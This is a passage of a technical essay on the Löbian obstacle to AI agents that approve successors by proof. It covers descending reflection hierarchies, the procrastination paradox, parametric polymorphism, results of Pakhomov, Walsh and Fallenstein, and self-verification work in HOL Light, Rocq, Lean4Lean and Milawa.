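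A builder must decide whether to approve a successor before the successor has found its proofs. If the successor is simple enough, the builder could calculate in advance what it would do in every situation and prove each action safe, but the builder would then have already done all of the successor's thinking. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff set this case aside with what they call the Vingean principle, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. If a builder can predict exactly what its successor will do, the successor is hardly more intelligent than the builder. The builder should therefore reason about the successor's actions only in general terms, for example by verifying that the motors never start without a valid proof.

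The general statement does not follow from its individual cases, even if each one would hold when checked. T proves "if T proves Safe(b), then Safe(b)" for each action b that it can already prove safe. T gives no such guarantee for the conclusions that the builder has not reached, which are the reason to build a cleverer successor.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also considered a more permissive rule, which lets the successor act if b is safe, if T proves that b is safe, if T proves that T proves it, and so on to any depth. To someone who believes T's theorems, these are all equally good reasons to act. But the successor still has to find a proof that its action meets the rule. From the source code, the builder learns only that T proves "b meets the rule at some depth". To conclude that b does meet the rule, the builder again needs the assumption "if T proves it, then it is so".

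### Going down one trust level at a time

The direct repair is to give the successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ together with uniform reflection for Tₙ, which puts it one trust level above Tₙ. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent with T₇ that builds a successor with T₆. Line 2 of the argument becomes "for every action b, if T₆ proves Safe(b), then Safe(b)". This is an axiom of T₇, so the agent can approve the successor. All these theories are consistent if ZFC with one inaccessible cardinal is consistent.

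The successor can then approve an agent that uses T₅. After seven approvals, the line reaches an agent that uses T₀, which cannot approve any successor by this method. Starting at an infinite level does not prevent this, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

Later agents can also prove fewer theorems than earlier ones. If the series starts from Peano arithmetic instead of ZFC, an agent with T₁ can prove that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. Peano arithmetic proves this separately for each starting number. T₁ proves that all these separate proofs exist, and reflection turns them into one general theorem. That agent's successor, with only Peano arithmetic, cannot prove the general theorem and might have to refuse an action whose safety depends on it.

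The agent cannot avoid the descent by leaving its code unchanged, because its later self would still reason in T₇, which cannot prove its own soundness. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, doing nothing counts as an action, so the agent needs a proof for that too unless it is the fallback.

### The procrastination paradox

The fixed-point lemma lets an axiom refer to the theory that contains it, so one could try to stop the descent by writing reflection for T into T itself. By Gödel's theorem, the resulting theory is inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares give a simple example of what goes wrong when an agent trusts itself this much.

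In the procrastination paradox, which Yudkowsky described in 2013, an agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. At each moment it can press the button, or do nothing and face the same choice a moment later. It reasons, "Suppose I wait. Next time I will either press the button, or wait because I have proved that the button will still get pressed. What I prove is true. So the button gets pressed either way, and waiting is fine." The agent reasons this way at every moment, so it always waits, and nobody ever presses the button.

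Consistent theories can lead to the same delay, so the inconsistency of T does not fully explain it. Suppose there is an infinite series of theories in which each one proves the *next* one sound, and each agent uses the theory after its predecessor's. No theory has to prove itself sound, and the series of agents never has to end. But each agent can still prove that someone will press the button even if it waits, because its successor will either press the button or wait, and will wait only with a proof that someone will press it. If the agents wait whenever they have such a proof, all of them wait, and each has a valid proof of the false statement that someone will press the button.

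Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed a series of this kind and showed that its theories are consistent if ZFC is. But Fallenstein points out in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that the theories have false theorems. The button example explains why some falsehood was unavoidable. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* describes the resulting dilemma, in which the strongest ways of trusting one's successors lead to inconsistency and weaker ones can lead to endless delay. A scheme that uses probabilities instead of formal proofs runs into nearly the same paradox.

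A comment in the discussion *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* objects that the agent's reasoning is an induction without a base case. Each agent relies on the next one to press the button, so none ever does. If the line of successors had to end, perhaps because the universe is finite, the last agent would have nobody to rely on and would press it. This diagnosis is right, and it explains why the descending trust levels avoid the paradox. An agent with T₀ cannot prove that waiting is fine, so it presses the button. But the diagnosis does not help a designer who wants a line of agents with no fixed end.

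An agent that uses ZFC avoids the paradox because of the Löbian obstacle. It cannot prove that its later self's conclusions are true, so it finds no justification for waiting and presses the button if that is its fallback. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. One way to ensure this is to use only theories whose theorems are all true. If an agent with such a theory waits because it has proved that someone will press the button, it might wait for a while but not forever, because the theorem would be false if no one ever pressed the button.

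### What the obstacle leaves open

Löb's theorem rules out a proof in T that T is right about the safety of every action. It does not prevent T from proving that a particular action is safe, however drastic, or that a weaker theory is sound. Lean, for example, can prove the soundness of the arithmetical theorems of each of its fragments with a fixed number of universes. Löb's theorem blocks certification of a successor only when the certification depends on the soundness of a theory at least as strong as the builder's. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), which discusses how language models might improve themselves, overstates the obstacle by taking it to forbid full certification of a successor, and settles for approximate trust over a limited period.

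The obstacle also differs from a limit on what programs can decide. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider a program called a gate, which must accept or reject every proposed update to an agent. In their simplest case, an update is an improvement if it outputs 1 on a certain input. For any gate that always reaches a decision, one can write an update that runs the gate on the update's own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts and 1 if it rejects. The gate therefore either accepts a bad update or rejects a good one. Gates that decide partly at random also fail, even if they are allowed to err a third of the time. Moser and colleagues have checked their main theorems in Lean.

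Moser and colleagues' result matters less to an agent that acts only on proofs. If T's theorems are true, such an agent never accepts a bad update, and its design already allows for rejecting some good ones. The Löbian obstacle is troublesome because the rejected updates include an ordinary copy of the agent, which nobody designed to fool it. Adding reflection for T as an axiom would let the agent approve that copy, but no added axiom could produce a gate that is always right. Moser and colleagues find that exhaustive testing works if the gate tests only how updates behave within a fixed number of steps. However, they also construct a chain of updates in which this limited score rises every time while the true score falls.

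For some goals, a line of successors can even continue forever. Fallenstein describes a series of theories, worked out with Paul Christiano, in which each theory proves the next one consistent:

```
Tₙ = PA + "if n does not code a ZFC proof of 0 = 1, then Con(Tₙ₊₁)"
```

For any particular n, Peano arithmetic can check whether n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, n does not, so Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁). The condition about ZFC keeps the series from becoming inconsistent. Without it, T₀ could prove that every theory in the series, including itself, is consistent. To prove this with the condition in place, T₀ would first have to prove that no number codes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, which is Con(ZFC).

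Fallenstein shows that the theories are consistent if ZFC is. If ZFC were inconsistent, some number n would code a proof of a contradiction, and Tₙ would add nothing to Peano arithmetic. The theory before it would be Peano arithmetic plus the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and so on back to T₀, which would be consistent. ZFC can carry out this argument, so it proves that either ZFC or T₀ is consistent. If T₀ were inconsistent, ZFC could prove that too, and would therefore prove its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent.

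Each theory is at least slightly weaker than the one before it, as Gödel's theorem requires, but none falls below Peano arithmetic. From some point on, they all have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of strength. Unlike the theories in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's series, they have only true theorems.

The theories prove only consistency, which justifies trust in statements of the form "all numbers pass this computable test" but not in every kind of conclusion. If Tₙ₊₁ proved a false statement of this form, some number would fail the test, Peano arithmetic would prove that it fails, and Tₙ₊₁ would contradict itself. So an agent can approve its successor if its goal is that some event, such as the destruction of the world, never happens, and a computer could in principle check whether the event has happened by any given time.

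Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that add up rewards over time, giving less weight to later ones. A series of finite comparisons is enough to show that one plan is at least as good as another. In each comparison, the agent counts the first plan's rewards up to some time, assumes the maximum after that, and compares the total with the second plan's rewards up to some other time. The method does not cover the goal of having someone eventually press a button, because no finite period of waiting proves that nobody ever will.

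## How many trust levels a line of successors uses up

Each time an agent approves a successor, the line drops one trust level, and the last agent must still have enough mathematics for its work. The possible length of the line depends on what separates one level from the next. If the levels differ by a universe, the first agent needs about one spare universe for each generation. If they differ by a reflection principle, one or two spare universes are enough for any number of generations fixed in advance.

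### Spending a universe on each approval

Suppose every agent in the line needs at least ZFC with five inaccessibles. By Carneiro's soundness theorem, this theory proves every statement about numbers that Lean proves with five universes, the latest figure for mathlib. Since the sets below a sixth inaccessible form a model of this theory, ZFC with six inaccessibles proves uniform reflection for its arithmetical theorems, so an agent with six can approve a successor with five. The same argument works for any number of inaccessibles, with each successor having one fewer than the agent that approves it.

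If the first agent uses Lean with N universes, it can build a tree model of ZFC with N − 2 inaccessibles and approve a successor that uses that theory. The line then loses one inaccessible at a time. With 12 universes, it looks like this:

```
Lean with 12 universes → ZFC + 10 inaccessibles → ZFC + 9 → ZFC + 8 → ZFC + 7 → ZFC + 6 → ZFC + 5
```

This line makes six approvals, and in general a line makes N − 6. This count combines Werner's and Carneiro's results, and no one appears to have published it. Like the universe counts, it is accurate only to within about one. If the agents all stayed in Lean, the argument for Lean's fragments could use up two universes per approval, which would make the line about half as long.

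N can be large. In the discussion that Rute started, Carneiro mentions that Lean's kernel has a highest universe level, because a computer can represent only finitely many, and he puts it at around 2²¹. An agent that started at that level could have about two million approvals in its line. They would last more than 5,000 years at one a day, but only 24 days at one a second. The faster rate may be the relevant one, because in Fallenstein and Soares's model an agent must approve its later self at every step, even if it leaves its code unchanged.

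### Spending a reflection principle instead

The line can go much further if the agents keep the same universes and give up only reflection principles. Define a series of theories:

```
S(0)     = ZFC with five inaccessibles
S(k + 1) = S(k) plus, for each arithmetical formula φ(x), the axiom
           ∀x (if S(k) proves φ(ẋ), then φ(x))
```

An agent that uses S(k + 1) can approve a successor that uses S(k), because the reflection it needs is an axiom. The trust levels that Fallenstein and Soares describe have the same design but start from ZFC, and they leave out the proof that one inaccessible makes them all consistent. For the series S(k), one more inaccessible is enough, and the proof gives more than consistency. Let κ be a sixth inaccessible:

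1. V_κ satisfies S(0) and has the ordinary natural numbers, so an arithmetical sentence is true in V_κ exactly when it is true.
2. Suppose V_κ satisfies S(k). If S(k) proves φ(m) for some number m, then φ(m) holds in V_κ and is therefore true.
3. By step 2, the reflection axioms for S(k) are true arithmetical sentences. By step 1 they hold in V_κ, so V_κ satisfies S(k + 1).
4. By induction, V_κ satisfies S(k) for every k, and everything that any of these theories proves about numbers is true.

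ZFC with six inaccessibles can carry out this proof for all k at once. It can state the induction hypothesis because V_κ is a set, and set theory can define truth in a set. No theory in the series can do this for the whole series, because it would then prove its own consistency.

The proof uses κ only to get a model of S(0) with the ordinary natural numbers. With seven universes, Lean's trees provide such a model. An agent that starts from Lean with seven universes can therefore approve a successor that uses S(k), for any k. If it used up universes instead, its line of successors would end after one approval.

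Suppose the agent chooses k = 1,000,000,000. The descriptions of S(1,000,000,000) and S(7) differ only in that number, and both theories have the same five inaccessibles. To approve a successor, an agent subtracts 1 from the counter, cites one reflection axiom, and proves from the successor's code that the successor acts only on proofs in the lower theory. The length of this proof barely depends on k.

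A billion approvals last 32 years at one approval a second, but only one second for a machine that takes a billion steps a second and has to approve itself at each step. With a counter of 10³⁰, which has 31 digits, the same machine could run for about 30 trillion years. The counter limits only the number of generations. An agent with S(k + 1) can approve many successors with S(k), and each of those can have many successors of its own.

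Every agent in the line can prove everything S(0) proves, including Goodstein's theorem and everything else mathlib proves about numbers. Each generation loses some theorems, since S(k + 1) proves Con(S(k)) and S(k) does not, but the obvious losses are statements about the consistency of the theories in the series.

### Which goals need how much reflection

S(k + 1) has reflection for every arithmetical formula, which is more than many goals need. How much reflection a goal needs depends on how its statement alternates between "for every" and "there is". Logicians call a statement Πₙ if it has n alternating blocks of these quantifiers, starting with "for every", followed by a test that a computer can carry out. A Σₙ statement has the same form but starts with "there is".

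The matching property of a theory is n-consistency. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) calls a theory n-consistent if it stays consistent when any true Πₙ sentence is added. This is equivalent to having no false Σₙ theorems, and also to having no false Πₙ₊₁ theorems.

| Goal | Form | What the builder must prove about the successor's theory |
| --- | --- | --- |
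| The reactor never overheats | Π₁: every moment passes a test | Consistency |
| Someone presses the button | Σ₁: some moment passes a test | 1-consistency |
| Every request gets an answer | Π₂: for every request, there is an answer | 1-consistency |
| The errors stop for good | Σ₂: there is a moment after which every moment is free of errors | 2-consistency |
| Every kind of error stops for good | Π₃: the same, for every kind of error | 2-consistency |

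For the reactor, Con(T) is enough, as in Fallenstein's series of theories, because a consistent theory proves no false Π₁ sentence.

The builder needs reflection for the sentence "if action b happens, then the reactor never overheats". Fallenstein points out that this sentence is also Π₁, as long as a finite calculation can settle whether b happens. For goals of this kind, the single axiom Con(S(k)) could therefore replace the reflection axioms in S(k + 1).

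The button requires more than consistency, because a consistent theory can prove that someone presses it when nobody ever does. Consistent theories can prove false Σ₁ sentences. For example, Peano arithmetic stays consistent when we add the false Σ₁ axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". A 1-consistent theory can't prove a false Σ₁ sentence, because it stays consistent when we add any true Π₁ sentence. If nobody ever pressed the button, "nobody presses it at any moment" would be a true Π₁ sentence, and adding it to a theory that proves someone presses the button would cause a contradiction.

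The goal about requests needs nothing further. If T proved this goal and it were false, some request would go unanswered. T would still prove that this request gets an answer, and that would be a false Σ₁ theorem.

### Counters that can wait

Designers have to choose a finite counter in advance, and an agent that reaches S(0) cannot approve another agent with S(0). The line also cannot add to its mathematics. An agent with S(k) might want a sixth inaccessible cardinal, but it could not prove that a successor with one was sound, because ZFC with six inaccessibles proves that S(k) is consistent.

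If the counter can be an infinite ordinal, the first agent doesn't have to choose a number at the start. Let S(ω) be S(0) plus the reflection axioms for every S(k) with k finite. An agent with S(ω) can look at its situation first and then approve a successor with any finite counter. An agent that starts from ω + 5 can put off that choice for five generations. One that starts from ω·2 can choose a number, count down to S(ω), and choose again. One that starts from ω² determines with its first choice how many later choices there will be.

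In general, S(α) is S(0) plus reflection for every S(β) with β below α. The proof with V_κ still works if transfinite induction replaces ordinary induction, so the same sixth inaccessible is enough for these counters too. Every line of successors still ends, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

Turing and Feferman studied this kind of repetition, and it has the same difficulty as Turing's result. An agent works with a notation for an ordinal, which is a program that compares the stages, rather than with the ordinal itself. *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (Pakhomov and Walsh, 2018) gives a general definition of repeated reflection that requires a proof that the stages form a line. It does not require a proof that every descent through them is finite, which many theories cannot prove or even express. A builder can therefore pass on a notation without knowing that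 it stands for an ordinal. If some program could list an endless descent through the stages, the theories along it would have false theorems. This is not a concern for a notation as simple as ω², which even weak theories can prove safe. For very large ordinals, recognizing a good notation may be as hard as the mathematics one wanted from it.

An agent can also use spare universes to refill a finite counter. ZFC with six inaccessibles proves the whole series above S(0) sound, and ZFC with five does the same for the series that starts from ZFC with four. An agent that has counted down to S(0) can therefore approve a successor with one fewer inaccessible and a fresh counter of any finite size. The successor loses some strength that mathlib's proofs use as written, but judging by the universe counts, mathlib's theorems may need little of that strength. If the work needs only HOL, the line of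 successors can refill its counter at every inaccessible on the way down and again below ZFC. This follows from the same proof, although no one appears to have published it as a plan for agents.

### A counter that no agent reads

In their paper on tiling agents, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff present a way for every agent in the line to use the same theory. Fallenstein proposed it, and it is called parametric polymorphism. Its theory contains a symbol, c, for a natural number whose value no axiom gives. Call the theory P, and let it consist of S(0) plus, for each arithmetical formula φ:

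```
If c > 0 and P proves φ(c), then φ(c − 1).
```

As with uniform reflection, φ may also mention other numbers, such as the code of an action. The fixed-point lemma allows the axioms of P to refer to P. Löb's theorem does not apply, because what P proves about c yields a conclusion only about c − 1.

Suppose the agent at step t acts only on a proof in P that the world stays safe until step t + c. Its successor acts one step later, so it must prove that the world stays safe until step t + 1 + c. If c is positive, the agent can apply the axiom to the successor's theorem, which lowers c by 1 and gives the safety until step t + c that the agent has to prove. If c is 0, the agent has to prove safety only for the present step, which it can check directly. In either case, it can approve a successor that uses P, and that successor can do the same.

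P is sound in a strong sense. Its theorems are true whichever number c stands for, as one can show by induction:

- If c stands for 0, the new axioms say nothing, so they are true.
- Suppose all the axioms are true when c stands for n. If P proves φ(c), then φ(n) is true. This is what the axiom says when c stands for n + 1, so the axioms are true in that case too.

A proof in P that the world stays safe until step t + c therefore guarantees safety until t + n for every n, and so forever. The agents cannot draw this conclusion themselves. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* explains that these agents think their successors might be inconsistent after step c. This does not matter for their goal, which covers only the steps up to c.

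The method therefore suits goals that divide into steps. It does not work for the goal that someone presses the button within c steps. A theorem of P must also hold when c is 0, so P can prove that goal only if someone presses the button immediately. This also prevents the procrastination paradox.

The LessWrong post tried to let c stand for an infinite ordinal, so that agents could prove that their line has no fixed end. Its author later withdrew the proposal because the proof has to replace c with c − 1, and an ordinal such as ω has no ordinal just before it. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) adapted the finite version to HOL, where they assume an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals.

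### Lines that never end

Fallenstein's infinite series of true theories, each of which proves the next one consistent, gives a line with no counter at all. The published version starts from Peano arithmetic, which would leave the agents with little mathematics. But one can build it on S(0) instead:

```
Uₙ = S(0) + "if n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC with six inaccessibles, then Con(Uₙ₊₁)"
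```

Exactly one sequence of theories fits a definition of this type, although the definition may seem circular because each theory's definition mentions the next. Stiennon writes up the proof, by Will Sawin and Fallenstein, in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*.

Fallenstein's consistency proof still works with S(0) in place of Peano arithmetic and ZFC with six inaccessibles in place of ZFC, because ZFC with six inaccessibles can use V_κ to prove that S(0), S(0) plus Con(S(0)), and so on are all consistent. The adapted proof, which seems to be unpublished, gives an endless line of agents that keeps all of mathlib's arithmetic, provided the goal is that something never happens.

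Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay had each found an endless series of this type long before, in answer to a question from Haim Gaifman. Their theorem, as Łełyk and Walsh restate it, also says that if a program lists consistent extensions of Peano arithmetic, then Peano arithmetic cannot prove that every theory on the list proves the next one consistent. Fallenstein notes the same limit for his own series. Each agent can check its own number n and approve its successor, but Peano arithmetic cannot prove in advance that every such approval will succeed.

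The line can also be endless if each agent only has to trust its successor's proofs about the button and the requests. Pakhomov and Walsh construct an endless, computable list of 1-consistent theories, each of which proves that the next is 1-consistent. Every theory on the list has the false axiom that a certain sound fragment of arithmetic proves a false Σ₁ sentence. An agent using one of these theories would be wrong about that fragment, but its theory would have no false Π₂ theorems, so the agent would be right whenever it proved that someone presses the button or that every request gets an answer.

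For goals like "the errors stop for good", no such list exists. Pakhomov and Walsh prove that no program can list an endless sequence of 2-consistent theories that each prove the next one 2-consistent. Let D be the sentence that some program does this. The proof shows that D contradicts EA, a weak theory of arithmetic that every theory on the list contains:

1. Reason in EA and assume D. Remove the first theory, T₀, from the list. Each remaining theory still proves the next one 2-consistent. This is a true Π₂ sentence, because it says that for every place on the list there is a proof.
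2. T₀ is 2-consistent, so adding this sentence to T₀ causes no contradiction.
3. T₀ also proves that T₁, which now heads the list, is 2-consistent. With the added sentence, T₀ therefore proves that the shortened list does everything D requires. So EA plus D is consistent.
4. EA plus D has now proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, it is inconsistent, so D is false.

For 1-consistent theories, the argument fails at step 2. These theories have to be compatible with every true Π₁ sentence, but the sentence about the shortened list is Π₂.

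The theorem applies to the series S(k), because reflection for all arithmetical formulas includes 2-consistency. No rearrangement of counters can make such a line endless while keeping its theories true. Albert Visser constructed an endless list of consistent theories, each of which proves every instance of uniform reflection for the next. But Łełyk and Walsh note that his theories are not even 1-consistent, so each proves a false sentence of the same form as "someone presses the button".

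An endless sequence might still exist if it is too complicated for a program to list. Walsh had left open whether a program could produce one if it were allowed to correct each entry a finite number of times. Łełyk and Walsh show that the answer depends on how the sequence presents its theories. If the sequence only has to specify each theory's axioms, an endless sequence of 2-consistent theories exists just beyond what a program can list. If it has to give a program for each theory's axioms, and the next theory has to be identifiable within each theory from the sequence's definition, then allowing corrections does not help. Neither result helps a builder much, because a builder has to be able to work out what theory it is giving its successor.

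With a still stronger form of reflection, even uncomputable sequences end. A Π¹₁ sentence says that every set of natural numbers has some arithmetical property, and a theory is Π¹₁-sound if every Π¹₁ sentence it proves is true. Pakhomov and Walsh prove that there is no infinite sequence of Π¹₁-sound theories in which each proves that the next is Π¹₁-sound. Their theorem applies to theories that contain ACA₀, a system of second-order arithmetic with the same consistency strength as Peano arithmetic.

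Because every descent ends, Pakhomov and Walsh can give each of these theories an ordinal rank, which measures how far down one can go from the theory by proofs of this kind. The rank is in effect the largest ordinal counter that the theory provides. For theories slightly stronger than ACA₀ and upward, it equals the proof-theoretic ordinal, a long-standing measure of strength based on the orderings that a theory can prove to have no endless descent. By this ranking, an agent that has counted down to S(0) still has an enormous counter left if its successors can manage with weaker mathematics.

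## How verified proof checkers have dealt with their own soundness

No one appears to have built a line of agents that approve their successors by proof. The nearest working cases are proof assistants that people have used to verify other proof assistants, or new versions of the same one. A proof checker acts only on proofs, as a self-verifying agent does, although all it ever does is accept theorems. Full trust in a new checker rests on two separate claims:

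- The logic is sound: every sentence that the rules derive is true.
- The program is faithful: every sentence that the program accepts is one that the rules derive.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem prevents a proof assistant from proving that its own logic is consistent, if it is, but the assistant can in principle prove that its kernel implements that logic faithfully. This requires no extra logical strength, because faithfulness is a fact about how a program handles formulas.

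### One universe above HOL

HOL Light has a kernel of about 400 lines. In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006), its author, John Harrison, used the system to prove that its own core logic is sound and consistent. Benzmüller and Kirchner recount that he did this twice. The first proof covers the logic without the axiom of infinity, so it can use a model with one individual, which full HOL Light can easily describe.

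The second proof also covers the axiom of infinity, so Harrison had to add an axiom to the system doing the proving. The new axiom provides a type I that is larger than the type of individuals, and whenever a set is smaller than I, so is its power set. All the types of the logic being examined then fit inside I, which does not have to be larger than V_{ω+ω}.

In Benzmüller and Kirchner's own formalization, the extra axiom, which adds a universe, is needed only to prove that HOL's single axiom of infinity is consistent. One can also require infinitely many individuals with an endless list of sentences ("there are at least 2 individuals", "there are at least 3", and so on). Plain Isabelle/HOL proves the whole list consistent, because a contradiction would use only finitely many of the sentences, and a large enough finite model satisfies those. This argument doesn't work for the single axiom,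 which has no finite model. But plain Isabelle/HOL does prove that if the single axiom is consistent, then it has a countable model.

Harrison's proofs did not cover definitions, the part of the kernel that lets users introduce new constants and types. Ramana Kumar, Rob Arthan, Magnus Myreen and Scott Owens extended the proofs to cover definitions and replaced Harrison's axiom with an assumption in the theorem. HOL then proves that if some type has a membership relation satisfying the axioms of set theory, HOL is sound. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem because HOL cannot prove that such a type exists.

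A sound logic is not much use in a leaky program. *Developments in Formal Proofs* describes two gaps in the original implementation, which is in the programming language OCaml. A feature known as "object magic" gets around OCaml's type system, which is supposed to stop anyone from creating a theorem without a proof. OCaml's strings could also be changed after the fact, so a user could prove one theorem and then edit it to state another. Kumar and colleagues closed these gaps by moving the kernel to CakeML, a related language with an exact mathematical definition and a verified compiler. Candle, a verified version of HOL Light that Oskar Abrahamsson, Myreen, Kumar and Thomas Sewell presented in 2022, extends the guarantee to the whole system. The argument has four links:

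1. Every sentence that HOL's rules derive is true in a set-theoretic model.
2. The kernel's functions, written out in logic, produce only sentences that the rules derive.
3. The CakeML program computes those functions.
4. The compiled machine code does what the CakeML program says.

Only the first link needs the set-theoretic assumption. The other three concern faithfulness, and ordinary HOL is strong enough for them.

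Assuming Con(HOL) would make a consistency proof much easier, but the proof would be circular. People have reasons to believe in a set like V_{ω+ω} other than HOL's long use without trouble. The set also provides a model of HOL, so HOL's theorems are true in that model as well as consistent.

### Reflection for agents in HOL

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, turned this soundness theorem into something an agent could use. Their tool for the proof assistant HOL4 proves statements of the form "if φ is provable in HOL, then φ":

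1. Assume a large cardinal and use it to build a model of HOL inside HOL4.
2. Given a sentence φ, write down its code ⌜φ⌝ and prove that ⌜φ⌝ is true in the model exactly when φ holds. This means matching HOL4's numbers with the model's numbers, its functions with the model's functions, and so on through every type that φ mentions.
3. By the soundness theorem, if HOL proves ⌜φ⌝, then ⌜φ⌝ is true in the model.
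4. So if HOL proves ⌜φ⌝, then φ holds.

A consistency proof doesn't need step 2, but an agent does, because it cares about its actual reactor, not a set that represents the reactor in a model. The tool has to repeat this step for each sentence because HOL cannot define truth for all of its own sentences at once. "Proof-producing" means the tool outputs a proof for HOL4's kernel to check, so a bug in the tool cannot create a false instance of the principle.

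Löb's theorem doesn't apply because "provable" here means provable without the large cardinal. Fallenstein and Kumar use an infinite hierarchy of cardinals for systems that repeatedly replace their own code. If HOL proves that φ follows from the existence of k of these cardinals, then assuming k + 1 is enough to build a model in which k exist and conclude φ. Leaving k unspecified gives the HOL version of parametric polymorphism. The number of cardinals serves as the counter that no agent reads.

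### Rocq and the assumption that programs stop

The usual way to prove Rocq consistent is to prove normalization, the property that every well-typed program eventually stops with a value. In Rocq, a proof is a program, and a proof of a contradiction would be a program that returns a member of an empty type. If normalization holds, no such program can exist, because it would have to stop with a member of a type that has none. Since normalization implies consistency, it follows from Gödel's theorem that Rocq cannot prove its own normalization unless it is inconsistent.

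Coq can verify a proof assistant for a smaller logic than its own. According to *Martin-Löf à la Coq* (2023), Bruno Barras and Benjamin Werner proved normalization in 1997 for the Calculus of Constructions, the core of Coq's logic without inductive types or the hierarchy of universes, and built a fully verified proof assistant for it in Coq. When Barras added the missing features two years later, he had to assume normalization.

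The MetaRocq project (formerly MetaCoq) makes the same assumption for nearly the full logic. *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (Sozeau, 2021) reports that the order of a computation's steps doesn't affect where it can lead, and that computing an expression never changes its type. The project also has a correct and complete type checker, meaning one that accepts exactly the well-typed expressions. The checker can't be defined in Rocq without the assumption, because Rocq accepts only functions that provably terminate, and the checker runs arbitrary Rocq programs when it compares types.

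MetaRocq also assumes without proof that the check deciding which recursive definitions are allowed is correct. According to *Lean4Lean*, that check has caused soundness bugs in Rocq. The verified checker cannot yet process Rocq's standard library because it lacks two features the library uses.

### The state of Lean4Lean

Rocq's assumption that computation always ends is false for Lean. Andreas Abel and Thierry Coquand found a short expression whose computation never ends in logics of this kind. Carneiro's checker Lean4Lean therefore stops with an error after 1,000 nested calls, a limit high enough for all of mathlib. Its correctness theorem covers only the cases in which it gives an answer, so the proof doesn't have to show that it always gives one.

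As a program, Lean4Lean is finished. It checks mathlib and the libraries beneath it in 59 minutes, compared with 45 for Lean's own kernel. The verification is only partly done:

| Part | State in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Working out types, simplifying expressions, and deciding whether two expressions are equal by definition | Proved correct, apart from the gaps below |
| Each expression has only one type, up to definitional equality | Conjectured |
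| Inductive types and extracting the fields of a structure | Program complete, theory unfinished |
| Adding a checked theorem to the library | Not verified |
| Soundness of Lean's logic in set theory | Proved on paper for an earlier version of Lean, not formalized |

So the verification supports the checker's judgments about a fixed library, but not yet the process of building one. The conjecture about types is hard for technical reasons, not because of Gödel's theorem. Carneiro points out in the *Lean4Lean* slides that it should hold even under contradictory assumptions, so proving it would not require proving Lean consistent. By contrast, Carneiro plans to use a large cardinal assumption to formalize the soundness proof, in the last row. *Lean4Lean: Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (POPL 2026) confirms that nobody has formalized that proof yet.

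The work has already exposed a serious bug. To save time, Lean stores a few facts about each expression, such as how many of its variables still lack a value. These facts share one 64-bit number, so each gets a limited number of bits. Carneiro found the bug while trying to prove the stored values correct. When a value was too large for its bits, Lean printed an error message and continued with 0, so the kernel proceeded as if there were no variables. A universe level built from about 16.8 million nested operations could trigger the bug. The kernel then treated two different levels as the same, which made it possible to prove that Prop equals Type 0, and from that a contradiction.

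Lean now crashes in this situation instead of carrying on. The verification still assumes that the stored number is always right. Lean's logic can refute this assumption, because a number stored in a fixed amount of space cannot be arbitrarily large. The logic doesn't account for the fact that nobody could actually construct an expression that is a counterexample.

### Milawa's stack of checkers

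Jared Davis's 2009 thesis, *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover*, describes Milawa, a proof assistant that approves a series of increasingly capable proof checkers without proving any logic sound. The eleven checkers, called levels, all use the same logic, a theory of recursive functions much like that of the proof assistant ACL2. Level 1 accepts only the most basic steps, such as substituting a term for a variable. Each later level accepts more kinds of steps, which makes proofs shorter, and Level 11 resembles a simplified ACL2.

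Before Milawa switches to Level 2, it requires a proof of this statement:

```
For all x and φ: if Level 2 accepts x as a proof of φ,
then there is a y that Level 1 accepts as a proof of φ.
```

To take a simplified example, suppose that Level 2's only new step goes straight from A → B and B → C to A → C. The approval then works like this:

1. Davis writes a function that expands the new step into the basic steps it abbreviates.
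2. T proves that Level 1 accepts the expansion, whatever A, B and C are.
3. By induction on the length of x, T proves the whole statement, since one can expand the new steps in x one after another.
4. Level 1 checks this proof, and Milawa switches to Level 2.
5. Level 2 checks a proof that Level 3 is faithful to Level 1, and so on up to Level 11.

Davis built the proofs with Level 11 before there was any reason to trust it. A program then translated the proof about each level into steps that the level below accepts. Going one level at a time kept the proofs to a manageable size.

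Löb's theorem applies to an agent that wants to prove □A → A, "if T proves A, then A". Milawa needs a different statement, that if Level 2 proves A, then Level 1 proves A. This statement relates provability at one level to provability at another, without claiming that A is true. When A is "0 = 1", it means that if Level 2 can prove a contradiction, so can Level 1. That would be correct even if both could, so the statement doesn't imply Con(T), and T can prove it without any reflection principle.

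We still have to trust T's theorem that Level 11 is faithful. This theorem is a Π₂ sentence, of the form "for every accepted proof there is a basic one", so it is true if T is 1-consistent. If T also proves that a simple enough function produces the basic proof, the claim becomes Π₁, and T only needs to be consistent. A skeptic who cares about one important theorem can avoid relying on T by expanding the theorem's proof and checking the result with Level 1, provided the expanded proof is not too long to check.

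Davis argues that Level 1 is simple enough for people to judge by reading it. Myreen and Davis later proved Milawa sound in HOL4, down to the machine code. Their proof uses the other method, in which a stronger system proves a weaker one sound.

Milawa's successive checkers cannot gain logical strength, because a successor that could prove even one sentence beyond T, such as Con(T), would not be faithful. Faithfulness also limits how much a checker can shorten proofs. A program can search for and find the basic version of any proof a faithful checker accepts, so some computable function limits how much longer the basic version is. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski showed in 1971 that a new axiom such as Con(T) can shorten proofs of theorems T already proves by more than any computable function allows. McLarty's worry about long proofs in weak theories therefore applies to a line of faithful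 checkers, whatever shortcuts they use.

### How many levels each project needed

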